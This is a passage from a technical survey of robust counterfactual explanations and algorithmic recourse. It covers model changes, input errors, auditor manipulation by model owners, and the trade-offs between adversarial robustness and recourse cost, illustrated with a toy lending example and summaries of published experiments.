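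The next table shows the average share of valid advice that survived all eight kinds of change, and how far that advice was from the original input. The APΔS method tests advice on 1,378 random weight changes. If fewer than 99.5% of possible changes were harmless, the advice would have at most about a 0.1% chance of passing every test.

| Method | Breast Cancer: survived | Breast Cancer: distance | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance |
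|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved person in the data | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| ROAR | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, lower threshold | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |

The mismatch is clearest on Breast Cancer, where 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small weight changes but only 11% survived new random starting weights. APΔS did well on HELOC, with shorter changes than the 2017 method. Dataset size may explain the difference. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how far the weights moved in a brief update, which gave a limit of about 0.0075 on Breast Cancer and 0.048 on HELOC.

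When they instead set the limit from networks retrained from scratch, it rose to between 0.6 and 1.0 on the two datasets they checked, and APΔS found no advice for anyone they tried. A set of weight changes wide enough to include full retraining can be too wide to allow any recourse. For example, if each of the toy bank's weights could move by 4, the lowest score would be negative at every point, so no advice would be safe.

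RNCE's results show that a certificate can help outside the set of model changes it covers. Its interval was only 0.005, yet 97.9% to 99.2% of its counterfactuals survived retraining across the four datasets. Much of this comes from using real people as counterfactuals, since they tend to be further from the decision boundary than the nearest counterfactual is. The interval test also contributes. On HELOC, 83% of counterfactuals survived when the search simply chose the nearest approved person, and 99% survived with the test, at about 10% more distance. The test seems to be a good filter for stable points, even though its proof doesn't cover retraining.

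ROAR looks better here than in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, at least on HELOC, where its advice was only about 10% further away than the 2017 method's. Kostrzewa and Zięba tuned ROAR to maximise validity first and then minimise distance, so some of the extreme distances in other studies may come from poor tuning. However, the table leaves out advice that was invalid from the start. On wine-quality data, only 73% of ROAR's suggestions worked on the original model, and only 68% of requests led to advice that worked both before and after a typical change.

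Kostrzewa and Zięba drew the old and new data from the same source, so none of their eight changes represents a shift in the economy or a stricter lending policy. The later business loans used to test ROAR come closer to representing such a change. A bank that keeps its old models could run a more direct test by generating advice with last year's model and checking how much of it would still lead to approval under this year's model.

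## Robust optimisation against errors in the input and in carrying out the advice

Even if the bank never changes its model, the applicant may not end up where the advice says. The bank may have recorded the wrong income, the applicant's working hours may fall while they are saving, or their raise may be slightly too small. The toy bank's nearest counterfactual, $(1.6, 1.8)$, leaves no margin for error because it lies on the decision boundary.

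The wording of the advice affects which errors matter. If the bank tells the applicant at $(1, 1)$ to raise the features by 0.6 and 0.8, an error in the recorded data shifts the end point as much as an equal error in following the advice. If the bank instead names the target values 1.6 and 1.8, an error in the recorded starting point does not matter as long as the applicant reaches those values. Most of the methods below assume that the error is added to the end point, so the same calculation covers both kinds of error.

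Missing data can cause such errors. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) requires the recommended change to work on the person's true values, even if the bank sees only some of them. Suppose the toy bank doesn't know $x_1$ and fills in 1.5. It then recommends increases of 0.42 and 0.56, which take the real applicant only to $(1.42, 1.56)$, where the score is −1.5.

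### Advice that works for every similar applicant

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, treat this as a problem in robust optimisation. They look for the cheapest change $a$ that would win approval for everyone in a set $B(x)$ of people similar to the applicant:

$$\min_a\; c(a)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(\tilde x+a)=1\ \text{ for every } \tilde x\in B(x).$$

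Here $c$ is the cost and $h$ the model's decision, with 1 meaning approval.

They prove that the cheapest ordinary advice always fails this test, however small the set is. Advice that left any room for error could ask for slightly less, so it wouldn't be the cheapest. (The theorem asks for a strictly convex cost, which straight-line distance is not, but the argument only needs a smaller change to cost less.)

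For a linear model, the robust problem is the ordinary counterfactual problem with a stricter threshold. An error of length $\epsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. In the toy bank example, an error of length $\epsilon = 0.2$ can lower the score by at most 1, so the applicant has to reach $3x_1+4x_2 = 13$ instead of 12. The nearest such point is $(1.72, 1.96)$, at a distance of 1.2.

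For a neural network, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the same alternation as ROAR, but the inner step searches for the similar person for whom the advice works worst, instead of the worst weights. This search uses projected gradient ascent, which can miss the true worst case, so the resulting advice is not guaranteed to be robust.

The advice was tested with the Carlini-Wagner attack on five datasets of loan applicants, defendants and census records. The attack made ordinary advice fail with errors of between 0.000001 and 0.01 standard deviations. For age in the Adult data, 0.01 standard deviations is about seven weeks. The robust advice for linear models always withstood the attack. For neural networks, it withstood errors of up to 0.01 standard deviations, but some of it failed when the allowed error was 0.1 or 0.5.

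Robust advice may not exist. If a model approves people only in bands narrower than the possible error, everyone can reach an approved point, but an error could still leave any of them with a rejection. For robust advice to exist, at least one approved point must have only approved points within the possible error, so the model itself must be somewhat robust.

A bank could instead promise to approve anyone who makes a reasonable attempt to follow its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that if the applicant's circumstances have worsened, the loan may harm both the bank and the borrower. This is a good objection when the applicant has lost a job, but it is weaker for tiny errors, because an applicant who falls 0.01 short of the approval threshold is about as likely to repay as one who reaches it.

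### When one feature affects another

Errors in different features often occur together. For example, someone whose income falls will usually save less too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues represent such links with a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each feature as a function of its causes. They generate similar people by changing the features and updating any others that depend on them.

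Suppose the toy bank's $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is savings, and each unit of income adds one unit of savings. Raising income by 1 then adds 7 to the score instead of 3, and an applicant who acts only on income needs an increase of 0.71. But an income shortfall now also reduces savings, which lowers the score further. The worst error of length 0.2 lowers the score by 1.61 points instead of 1, so safe advice must raise income by 0.94.

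If the bank ignored the link, it would ask for increases of 1.67 without protection and 2.00 with it. The causal version therefore requires smaller increases in this example, but protection raises them by 32% instead of 20%. These figures depend on knowing the causal equations. For two of their real datasets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assumed causal graphs from earlier work and fitted the equations to the data.

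### Moving part of the burden to the bank

Robust advice makes the applicant pay for uncertainty that they may not have caused. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that the bank share this burden by training a model that makes safe advice cheaper. They add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mu_1\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\bigl|h(x+\delta)-h(x)-\nabla h(x)^\top\delta\bigr|+\mu_2\lVert\nabla_U h(x)\rVert.$$

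Here $h$ is the model's output before the bank applies its threshold, and $\nabla_U h$ is its gradient with respect to the features people can't change. The first term makes the model behave almost linearly near each training example. It comes from a defence against adversarial examples called local linearity regularisation. The second term makes the model rely less on features people can't change.

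The second term helps because errors in those features still affect the decision. If the toy applicant can change only $x_1$, protection against errors of length 0.2 adds 0.33 to the required increase. Halving the bank's weight on $x_2$ would reduce this addition to 0.24.

In the experiments, the penalty increased the share of people with robust recourse by up to 100%, usually with similar or less effort required of them. The model's accuracy fell by up to 3%, but didn't fall on three of the five datasets. Training only on features that people can change also made robust recourse more common, but often gave poor predictions. For neural networks, both terms of the penalty were necessary. Altmeyer and colleagues later used counterfactual training to pursue both adversarial robustness and less reliance on unchangeable features.

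### Accepting some risk of failure

A guarantee against every error in a set can be more than an applicant wants to pay for. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, let the applicant choose an acceptable chance of failure instead. Their method, PROBE, assumes that the applicant misses the advised point by a random amount, with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature. For a linear model, advice $x'$ then fails with probability

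$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

At the boundary, $f(x') = 0$ and the probability is one half, however small $\sigma$ is, because half of all symmetric errors fall on the wrong side. To lower the failure rate to $r$, the advised point must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-r)$ beyond the boundary. For the toy applicant with $\sigma = 0.2$, this gives the following distances.

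| Accepted failure rate | Distance the applicant must move |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 35% | 1.08 |
| 16% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.26 |
| 5% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 1.47 |

A 10% failure rate therefore requires a greater distance than complete safety against errors of length 0.2, which requires a distance of 1.2. The guarantee assumes that no error is longer than 0.2, whereas the failure rate is calculated with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of two features, which makes 61% of errors longer than 0.2. The component of the error towards refusal exceeds 0.2 in about 16% of cases, so advice at a distance of 1.2 fails that often.

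PROBE closely resembles randomised smoothing. With two classes, if a share $p$ of an input's noisy copies receives the winning class, Cohen and colleagues' certificate covers changes of length up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is PROBE's margin when $p = 1-r$. But smoothing uses the majority vote over noisy copies as the decision, so a bank would have to adopt the smoothed model. PROBE does not change the bank's model, and the applicant's decision depends on a single draw from the noise.

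For non-linear models, PROBE applies the formula to a linear approximation of the model around the current candidate. It follows the gradient until the candidate is approved and its estimated failure rate is low enough. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it with features scaled from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a target failure rate of 35%. The table gives the failure rate for logistic regression, with the sum of the changes in brackets.

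| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 46% (0.62) | 47% (0.22) | 45% (0.49) |
| PROBE | 34% (1.56) | 28% (0.63) | 24% (0.60) |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 2% (2.68) | 0% (1.74) | 35% (1.27) |
| ROAR | 0% (3.56) | 0% (2.99) | 0% (1.74) |

Pawelczyk and colleagues say that PROBE's advice requires changes a third as large as those of the two worst-case methods and is also more robust. For logistic regression, the table shows PROBE to be more robust in only one of six comparisons, the one with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. In the other five, PROBE's changes are smaller partly because the method allows its advice to fail much more often, about a third of the time.

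The worst-case methods may also appear to require larger changes to the input than they need to. Pawelczyk and colleagues set the error bound for both methods to 0.01. If that bound is in the same units as the noise, an exact solution to the problem posed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would end only 0.01 past the boundary and fail 46% of the time. The reported failure rates of 0% and 2% suggest that the search went much farther past the boundary than the bound required.

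PROBE has a clearer advantage for neural networks. PROBE found advice for at least 99% of people on each dataset, while the method from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found advice for 2% to 6%. On Adult, the changes ROAR recommended had an average size of 19.8, compared with 1.43 for PROBE.

In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) let the applicant choose a target for the model's predicted probability of approval, then look for the smallest change that brings the prediction close to it. Their model is made of logical rules, so they can trace differences in confidence to particular rules. They report perfect robustness on several benchmarks, and a recourse cost of only 0.10 on data about survival after breast-cancer surgery with a target of 92%. The four datasets are small, with at most 1,500 examples and five features.

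Confidence is only an indirect measure of safety. If the toy bank converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, 92% confidence corresponds to a score of 2.44. Advice with that score lies 0.49 beyond the line and fails 0.7% of the time when $\sigma = 0.2$. If the bank multiplied its weights and intercept by 10, its decisions would stay the same, but the model would reach 92% only 0.05 beyond the line, where advice fails 40% of the time. Abeyrathna and colleagues require calibrated probabilities, which rules out arbitrary rescaling. But even a calibrated model's confidence can rise steeply if outcomes change sharply near the boundary.

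### Ranges instead of single points

Applicants may find a range easier to use than a point with a hidden safety margin. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that promises approval at any salary between $50,000 and $54,200. The method finds the nearest point that the model would still approve if every feature were off by up to a chosen amount. The approved region around that point is a box, so the applicant can choose a value for each feature independently within its range.

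The method alternates between two problems:

1. The master problem finds the point nearest to the applicant that works for every error on a list. At first, the list contains only "no error".
2. The adversarial problem looks for the error that does most damage to this point. If that error leads to a refusal, the method adds it to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose the toy bank allows errors of up to 0.2 in each feature. The master problem first returns $(1.6, 1.8)$. The worst error lowers both features by 0.2, which gives a score of −1.4. With that error on the list, the master problem returns about $(1.77, 2.02)$, at a distance of 1.28. No allowed error from that point leads to a refusal, so the method stops. The bank can tell the applicant to bring $x_1$ to between 1.57 and 1.97 and $x_2$ to between 1.83 and 2.22.

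For a linear model, the stricter threshold gives this answer directly. The alternation is useful for decision trees and neural networks, where a new point can have a different worst error. Maragno and colleagues solve both problems with mathematical programming, which finds the true worst error instead of a local one. Trees need an extra step because their output jumps, so the adversary could keep returning ever smaller violations forever. Maragno and colleagues replace the jumps with a continuous function that falls as a point moves deeper into a refused region.

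Maragno and colleagues take the "adversarial" step from robust optimisation work published in 2008 and 2009, not from research on adversarial examples, which had not yet been described for deep networks.

Exact search makes a large difference to reliability. Maragno and colleagues compared their method with that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, using ten cases per network. The table shows how often each method found a point at least the required distance from the boundary.

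| Data and hidden units | Required distance | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Maragno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, 50 | 0.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Banknotes, 50 | 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes, 50 | 0.1 | 60% | 100% |
| Diabetes, 50 | 0.2 | 0% | 80% |
| Radar signals, 50 | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Radar signals, 50 | 0.2 | 30% | 100% |

The drawback of the method is its computing time. On the diabetes data, with an allowed error of 0.05 per feature, the search took about a second per person for a network with 10 hidden units and 6 seconds for one with 100. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, all 20 searches reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, though the method could still return a smaller region, with an average allowed error of 0.022. Solving the master problem, which grows with each added error, takes most of the time.

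The bank also has to choose the size of the region. For Gaussian errors, Maragno and colleagues give a formula for the radius that contains a chosen share of them. For two features with $\sigma = 0.2$, a circle containing 90% of errors has a radius of 0.43, so the toy applicant would have to move 1.43. The failure rate is then only 1.6%, because most errors outside the circle don't point towards refusal. With 25 features, the radius rises to 1.17, while PROBE's margin for a linear model is still 0.26. Turning a probability into a worst-case set this way can greatly increase how far the applicant has to move.

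A safety margin may be unnecessary if a person can try again. Maragno and colleagues describe an alternative by Virgolin and Fracaros, which picks advice that takes little effort to correct after a setback. In a toy example, an applicant who falls 0.2 short can continue for another 0.2, and those who succeed the first time need no extra effort. This approach doesn't help someone who has only one chance, for instance because of a deadline.

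*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alternating scheme but shapes the region to match how features vary together among refused people. If both of the toy bank's features have a standard deviation of 1 and the radius is 0.2, a correlation of 0.8 between the features raises the safe distance from 1.2 to 1.27, because they tend to fall together. A correlation of −0.8 lowers it to 1.10. However, a correlation across people doesn't necessarily describe one person's errors. For example, older applicants may have higher incomes, but missing an income target doesn't change an applicant's age.

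Protection against errors in the input doesn't ensure protection against changes in the model. The point $(1.72, 1.96)$ is safe against any error of length 0.2, but the bank refuses it if both weights fall by 0.3. Maragno and colleagues draw the same conclusion from an example that contains an arithmetic mistake, and the advice in it survives the change to the model. Their conclusion still holds, because moving their applicant further along the first feature corrects the example.

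### Counterfactuals that mislead an auditor

None of the cases above involves an adversary. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) studies a model owner who wants to favour one group without an auditor noticing. The auditor compares the average cost of recourse for the two groups. Slack and colleagues showed that the owner can train a model that passes this check but offers members of the favoured group much lower-cost recourse after a small change to their records. In one illustration, the change was half a year of age.

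The deception works because common search methods follow a gradient from the person's data and can stop at a poor local solution. The search finds a counterfactual that requires large changes when it starts from the real record, but one that requires only small changes when it starts from a slightly altered record. The table shows the average size of the changes required in data on violent crime in US communities, where the protected group is communities with a Black majority.

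| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| 2017 method, sparse version | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototype-guided search | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The cost fell by a factor of 20 for the 2017 method and by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 for the others. On German Credit, where the search used 7 features instead of 99, the factor was about 2. The manipulated models were about as accurate as unmanipulated ones, and tests for outliers did not detect the manipulation.

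Most defences against adversarial examples protect a model from someone who controls its input, so they don't help against this adversary, who controls the model and would have to carry out any adversarial training. A safety margin around the advice doesn't help either, because a counterfactual can be perfectly robust and still require large changes.

The auditor can instead make the search harder to manipulate. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the owner could shrink the changes required of the favoured group by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. With a random starting point, the factor was 4.3. This supports the 2017 method's use of several random starting points. Restricting the search to fewer features and using a smaller model also made manipulation harder, but cutting the model to a quarter of its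 size lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%.

An exact search would prevent this trick. The nearby counterfactuals were on average only 1.8 from the favoured group's real records, so a search that always found the nearest counterfactual couldn't have reported 35.3. If everyone can make the same changes, two people's distances to their nearest counterfactuals can't differ by more than the distance between the two people. Slack and colleagues call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal. Vidal and Ferry also see global guarantees as a main advantage of exact solvers in audits, but warn about their scalability. The manipulated networks had four layers of 200 units, and the method of Maragno and colleagues already had difficulty with some networks of 100 units.

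Exact search doesn't help if the developer lies about which input the model received. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies developers who answer a query about one input with the model's response to another. Its detector has to work on models that weren't used to train it, so 240 of the study's 1,500 small classifiers were kept for testing. An auditor with access to the deployed model and the stored records could check the answers directly.

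The owner may not need to manipulate the model to make it look good. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that one decision can have many valid counterfactuals, and a provider can show only the favourable ones. Even auditors with full access to the procedure may not notice, because closeness, plausibility and sparsity often vary more between ordinary counterfactuals than they change through cherry-picking. The paper therefore recommends standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For example, a regulator could fix the distance measure and the permitted changes in advance and require the nearest counterfactual, so that the provider could choose only between equally near ones.

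## Whether robust models make recourse harder to obtain

Adversarial training makes a model more likely to give the same output when its input changes slightly. This helps a bank whose applicants might falsely claim to own two pets, but an honest improvement, such as a modest rise in income, can also be a small change. If that rise doesn't affect the robust model's decision, the applicant has to do more to get the same loan.

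In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju trained ordinary and robust versions of the same models and compared the recourse each one offered. They used logistic regressions and small neural networks, trained on German Credit, Adult and a version of COMPAS with 18,876 defendants. For the robust versions, they used adversarial training at seven radii from 0.02 to 0.3, where the radius is the largest change the attacker may make. The recourse methods included the 2017 method, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres. Growing Spheres samples random points around the applicant and adjusts the distance until it finds one with the desired class.

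Recourse always required larger changes to the input under the robust models, and the difference grew with the training radius. Validity fell, reaching zero on average for models trained at radii above 0.2. Deeper or wider networks on the Adult data gave similar results.

Krishna and colleagues measured validity with a limited search, so zero validity doesn't necessarily mean that nobody could get a loan. If applicants can change every feature and the model approves at least one possible input, then every applicant has a valid counterfactual. So either the searches stopped too early or the models approved nobody. Krishna and colleagues remark that robustness makes the search take a lot of computation, which suggests that the searches stopped too early. The costs at radii of 0.25 and 0.3 are also hard to interpret, because they must come from longer searches or from advice that failed.

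### What the theorems prove

Krishna and colleagues support the experiments with theorems. For linear models and the 2017 method, the main one is

$$\lVert\zeta_{NR}\rVert-\lVert\zeta_R\rVert\;\le\;\lambda\,\frac{2\lVert w_{NR}\rVert+\Delta}{\lVert w_{NR}\rVert\,(\lVert w_{NR}\rVert-\Delta)}.$$

Here $\zeta_{NR}$ and $\zeta_R$ are the changes recommended under the ordinary and the robust model, $w_{NR}$ is the ordinary model's weight vector, and $\Delta$ limits how far apart the two weight vectors can be. The left side is the ordinary cost minus the robust cost, so the theorem limits how much *lower* the cost of recourse can be under the robust model. It does not establish whether that cost is lower or higher than under the ordinary model.

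The appendix proves a two-sided version, which bounds the absolute value of the difference by the same amount. This doesn't show whether the difference is positive or negative either. Even for two identical models, with $\Delta = 0$, the bound allows a difference of up to $2\lambda/\lVert w_{NR}\rVert$ in either direction.

The bound also rests on a faulty cost formula. Krishna and colleagues give the recommended change as

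$$\zeta=\frac{m\,\lambda}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the target score and the present one. The correct formula, derived earlier for the same objective, has no $\lambda$ in the numerator. For the toy bank's applicant at $\lambda = 0.01$, the printed formula gives a cost of 0.01 and the correct one gives 1.00. The paper's own version for wide neural networks omits the extra $\lambda$. The error probably comes from the matrix slip in the 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which Agarwal and Lakkaraju co-wrote.

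With a small $\lambda$, the two-sided bound can fail badly. Suppose adversarial training shrinks the toy bank's weights from $(3, 4)$ to $(2.4, 3.2)$ and leaves the intercept at −12. The applicant's cost rises from 1 to 1.6. The weights have moved by 1, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the bound allows the two costs to differ by only 0.0055. Krishna and colleagues found no violations in their experiments, so they presumably used a larger $\lambda$ or $\Delta$.

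Their validity theorem has a different problem. It says that the ordinary model gives its own counterfactual $x'_{NR}$ at least as high a probability of approval as the robust model gives its counterfactual $x'_R$, provided that

$$|f_{NR}(x'_R)-f_{NR}(x'_{NR})|\le\Delta\,\lVert x'_R\rVert.$$

The theorem can't be right as stated. If both models recommend the same point, the left side of its condition is zero, so the condition holds even when the robust model gives that point the higher score. The proof takes absolute values on both sides of an inequality, which isn't a valid step.

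The claim that robust models make recourse harder to obtain therefore depends on the experiments. The theory is stronger for robust counterfactuals. *ElliCE* (2026) proves that, for linear models, the nearest robust counterfactual gets strictly further away as the required robustness increases.

### What drives the cost

In the toy bank, the distance an applicant must move depends on both how far away the boundary is and how quickly the score rises. Halving the weights and intercept gives the score $1.5x_1+2x_2-6$. No decision changes, and the applicant at $(1, 1)$ still has to move by 1 to cross the boundary. But if the search requires a score of 1, the distance rises from 1.2 to 1.4, because each extra point of score now takes twice as much movement.

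Flatter scores can also reduce validity. Suppose the search aims for a score of 0.5 and gives distance a weight of 2. With the original bank, the search moves the applicant by 1.02, which is enough for approval. With the same settings and the halved bank, it moves the applicant by only 0.91, and the bank refuses.

Adversarial training tends to flatten scores in this way. An attacker who can change each of the toy bank's features by 0.2 can shift a score by 1.4, and halving the weights halves that shift. Training against the attack therefore favours smaller weights.

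Flatter scores can't fully explain why Krishna and colleagues found that robust models require larger changes. Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE stop when the class changes, whatever the score, yet they too recommended larger changes, so the boundaries had probably also moved. The increase was largest for the 2017 method on most datasets. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the other two methods did better because they sample more points, but the 2017 method's score target could be another reason.

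The bank has some choice in how much confidence to demand. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers applicants competing for limited places, where the acceptance threshold rises as others follow their advice. Giving each applicant a personal score target achieved higher validity after this shift but required larger changes from applicants. A common target generally offered a better trade-off at low to medium validity. If a robust model has flatter scores, its applicants must make larger changes to exceed the current threshold by the same margin.

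The effect on the boundary depends on the data. Suppose a lender uses one feature, which averages 0 among people who would default and 2 among people who would repay, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two groups' shares of applicants. If an attacker can shift anyone by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the approval threshold with the fewest errors under attack is

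$$t = 1+\frac{\ln(p/q)}{2-2\varepsilon}.$$

When three quarters of applicants would default, the threshold is 1.55 without an attacker, 2.10 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 6.49 at $\varepsilon = 0.9$. A typical refused applicant therefore needs a larger change to be approved, and at the highest threshold recourse is practically impossible. When three quarters would repay, the threshold falls from 0.45 without an attacker to −0.10 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the bank approves the average defaulter without any change. In this example robustness moves the boundary away from the larger group, so it can make recourse harder or easier depending on which group is larger.

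A neural network's boundary is more flexible and can bend around individual applicants. If the network is trained until no change of length up to 0.2 to a training example alters its decision, a refused applicant in those data must move at least 0.2 to be approved. The toy applicant at $(1.55, 1.75)$ was only 0.07 from approval, so the required distance nearly triples. The applicant at $(1, 1)$ was already 1 away and may not have to move any further. The added distance therefore falls mainly on the applicants who were closest to approval.

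### A different radius for each person

*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) is a reply to an earlier version of Krishna and colleagues' *On the Impact of Adversarially Robust Models on Algorithmic Recourse*. Hardy and colleagues argue that the problem is the single fixed radius, because some people really are close to the other class, and a model shouldn't resist their small changes as strongly as everyone else's.

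They tested two existing ways of adapting the radius:

- Instance-adaptive training gives each example its own radius $\varepsilon_i$. After each round, the radius grows by a constant factor if the attack failed and shrinks if it succeeded.
- Max-margin training (MMA) pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified example until it is $d_{\max}$ away, and uses the ordinary loss for the examples the model gets wrong.

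The second method minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\bigl(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\bigr)+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(f_\theta(x_j),y_j),$$

where $d_\theta$ is the distance from an example to the boundary and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two sums.

Hardy and colleagues used the Adult dataset without its categorical features, 9,871 home-equity credit records and the 150,000 records of Give Me Some Credit. They trained seven networks on each dataset: one with ordinary training, one with each of the two adaptive methods, and four with fixed radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They then used C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and the 2017 method to look for recourse for 1,000 refused people.

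Recourse required smaller changes under both adaptive methods than under training with a fixed radius, and under MMA the changes were almost the same size as for the ordinary network. MMA also kept about as many counterfactuals that change no feature by 0.05 or more as the ordinary network had. Its accuracy stayed close to the ordinary network's, while instance-adaptive training lost about as much accuracy as training with a fixed radius of 0.05 to 0.1.

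The adaptive networks were less robust than the fixed-radius networks within the latter's training radius, although they deteriorated more slowly beyond it. MMA's gains in robustness were moderate but consistent.

These results also show that factors other than the size of the larger group affect how hard recourse is to obtain. In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of people have the favourable label, so recourse should be easier under a fixed radius, going by the one-feature example. But fixed-radius training made recourse harder to obtain than the adaptive methods did.

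Hardy and colleagues rightly call MMA's combination of robustness and easy recourse unintuitive. Under a single distance measure, a refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is also the nearest successful attack, so no training method can move one farther away without moving the other. If MMA made a model more robust without making recourse harder for refused applicants, the added robustness must have come from somewhere other than those applicants.

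It could have come from measuring distance in two ways. Their attacks limited the largest change to any feature, while their main cost was straight-line distance. If the toy bank gave the applicant the same score of −5 but used weights of $(5, 0)$, the straight-line cost would still be 1. The smallest successful attack would rise from 0.71 to 1, because changing the second feature would no longer help the attacker.

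That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Hardy and colleagues still found counterfactuals requiring very small changes when they measured them by the largest change. Robustness may instead have increased mostly for approved people, who are included in the attack tests but not in the measurements of recourse. This would protect approved applicants against small errors in their data, but it would give a lender little security, since few of them would falsify their records to get refused. Reporting the distance to the boundary separately for approved and refused people would show whether this happened.

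### Training a model to offer recourse

A lender that cares most about recourse could run adversarial training in reverse. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, train a model so that small changes *do* lead to approval:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[L(g_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in\Delta}L(g_\theta(x+\delta),1)\Bigr].$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the model's score, and $\Delta$ is now the set of changes a person could reasonably make. Ross and colleagues look for the most helpful change rather than the worst one, and train the model to approve the changed input.

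Suppose the toy bank's applicant can raise only $x_2$, by at most 1. Approval needs a rise of 1.25, so the applicant has no recourse. If training changes the score to $3x_1+5x_2-13$, the applicant still scores −5, but a rise of 1 is now enough.

To guarantee recourse, Ross and colleagues then lower the approval threshold using a separate dataset. They can ensure, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse. The guarantee assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. A bank could meet it by approving everybody, so its value depends on how accurate the model remains.

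The tests covered four datasets and allowed changes of up to 0.75 standard deviations in one or two features. The table shows the results before the guarantee was applied. Recourse is the share of refused people for whom a gradient search found a permitted change that reversed the refusal.

| Dataset | Recourse, ordinary | Recourse, new training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
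| Adult | 21% | 50% | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 58% | 100% | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| Bail | 32% | 100% | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| German Credit | 80% | 86% | 60.0% | 52.7% |

Ross and colleagues say they improved recourse without sacrificing accuracy, but accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on COMPAS and 7 on German Credit. The two perfect recourse scores are also less impressive than they look, because each covers only the people the model refused, roughly 2% of those tested, or about ten in a test set of 500. Ross and colleagues report recourse both for refused people and for everyone, counting approvals as recourse, so one can calculate how many people each model approved. Approvals rose from about 72% to 98% on COMPAS and from about 95% to 98% on the bail data.

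The Adult dataset is the better test, because the share of people approved stayed at about a third while recourse more than doubled. However, the guarantee reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.64 to 0.53 for the new model and from 0.70 to 0.40 for the ordinary model.

The method also made some recommended changes more sensitive to noise. When Ross and colleagues added a little noise to the changes on the Adult dataset, 86.5% still worked, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. On COMPAS and the bail data, all of them still worked.

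### Whether the lost counterfactuals would have helped

Defenders of robust models can reply that the counterfactuals requiring only small changes weren't worth having. If a small change alters the model's decision without making an applicant more likely to repay, a robust model takes away nothing of value by not responding to it. Hardy and colleagues accept part of this argument, pointing out that advice to make such changes puts both lender and borrower at financial risk. Altmeyer and colleagues use the same argument to explain why counterfactuals for handwritten digits required larger changes after counterfactual training.

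The reply would also make the method of Ross and colleagues look dangerous, because their objective rewards approval after the change whether or not the applicant would then repay. They recognise the problem but say they can't test it directly, since nobody knows the true labels of hypothetical people. Instead, they checked whether classifiers could tell the recommended profiles from real ones, and accuracy was between 47% and 56%, about the same as guessing. But a profile will usually stay realistic after a change of less than one standard deviation in one or two features, even if the change doesn't make repayment more likely.

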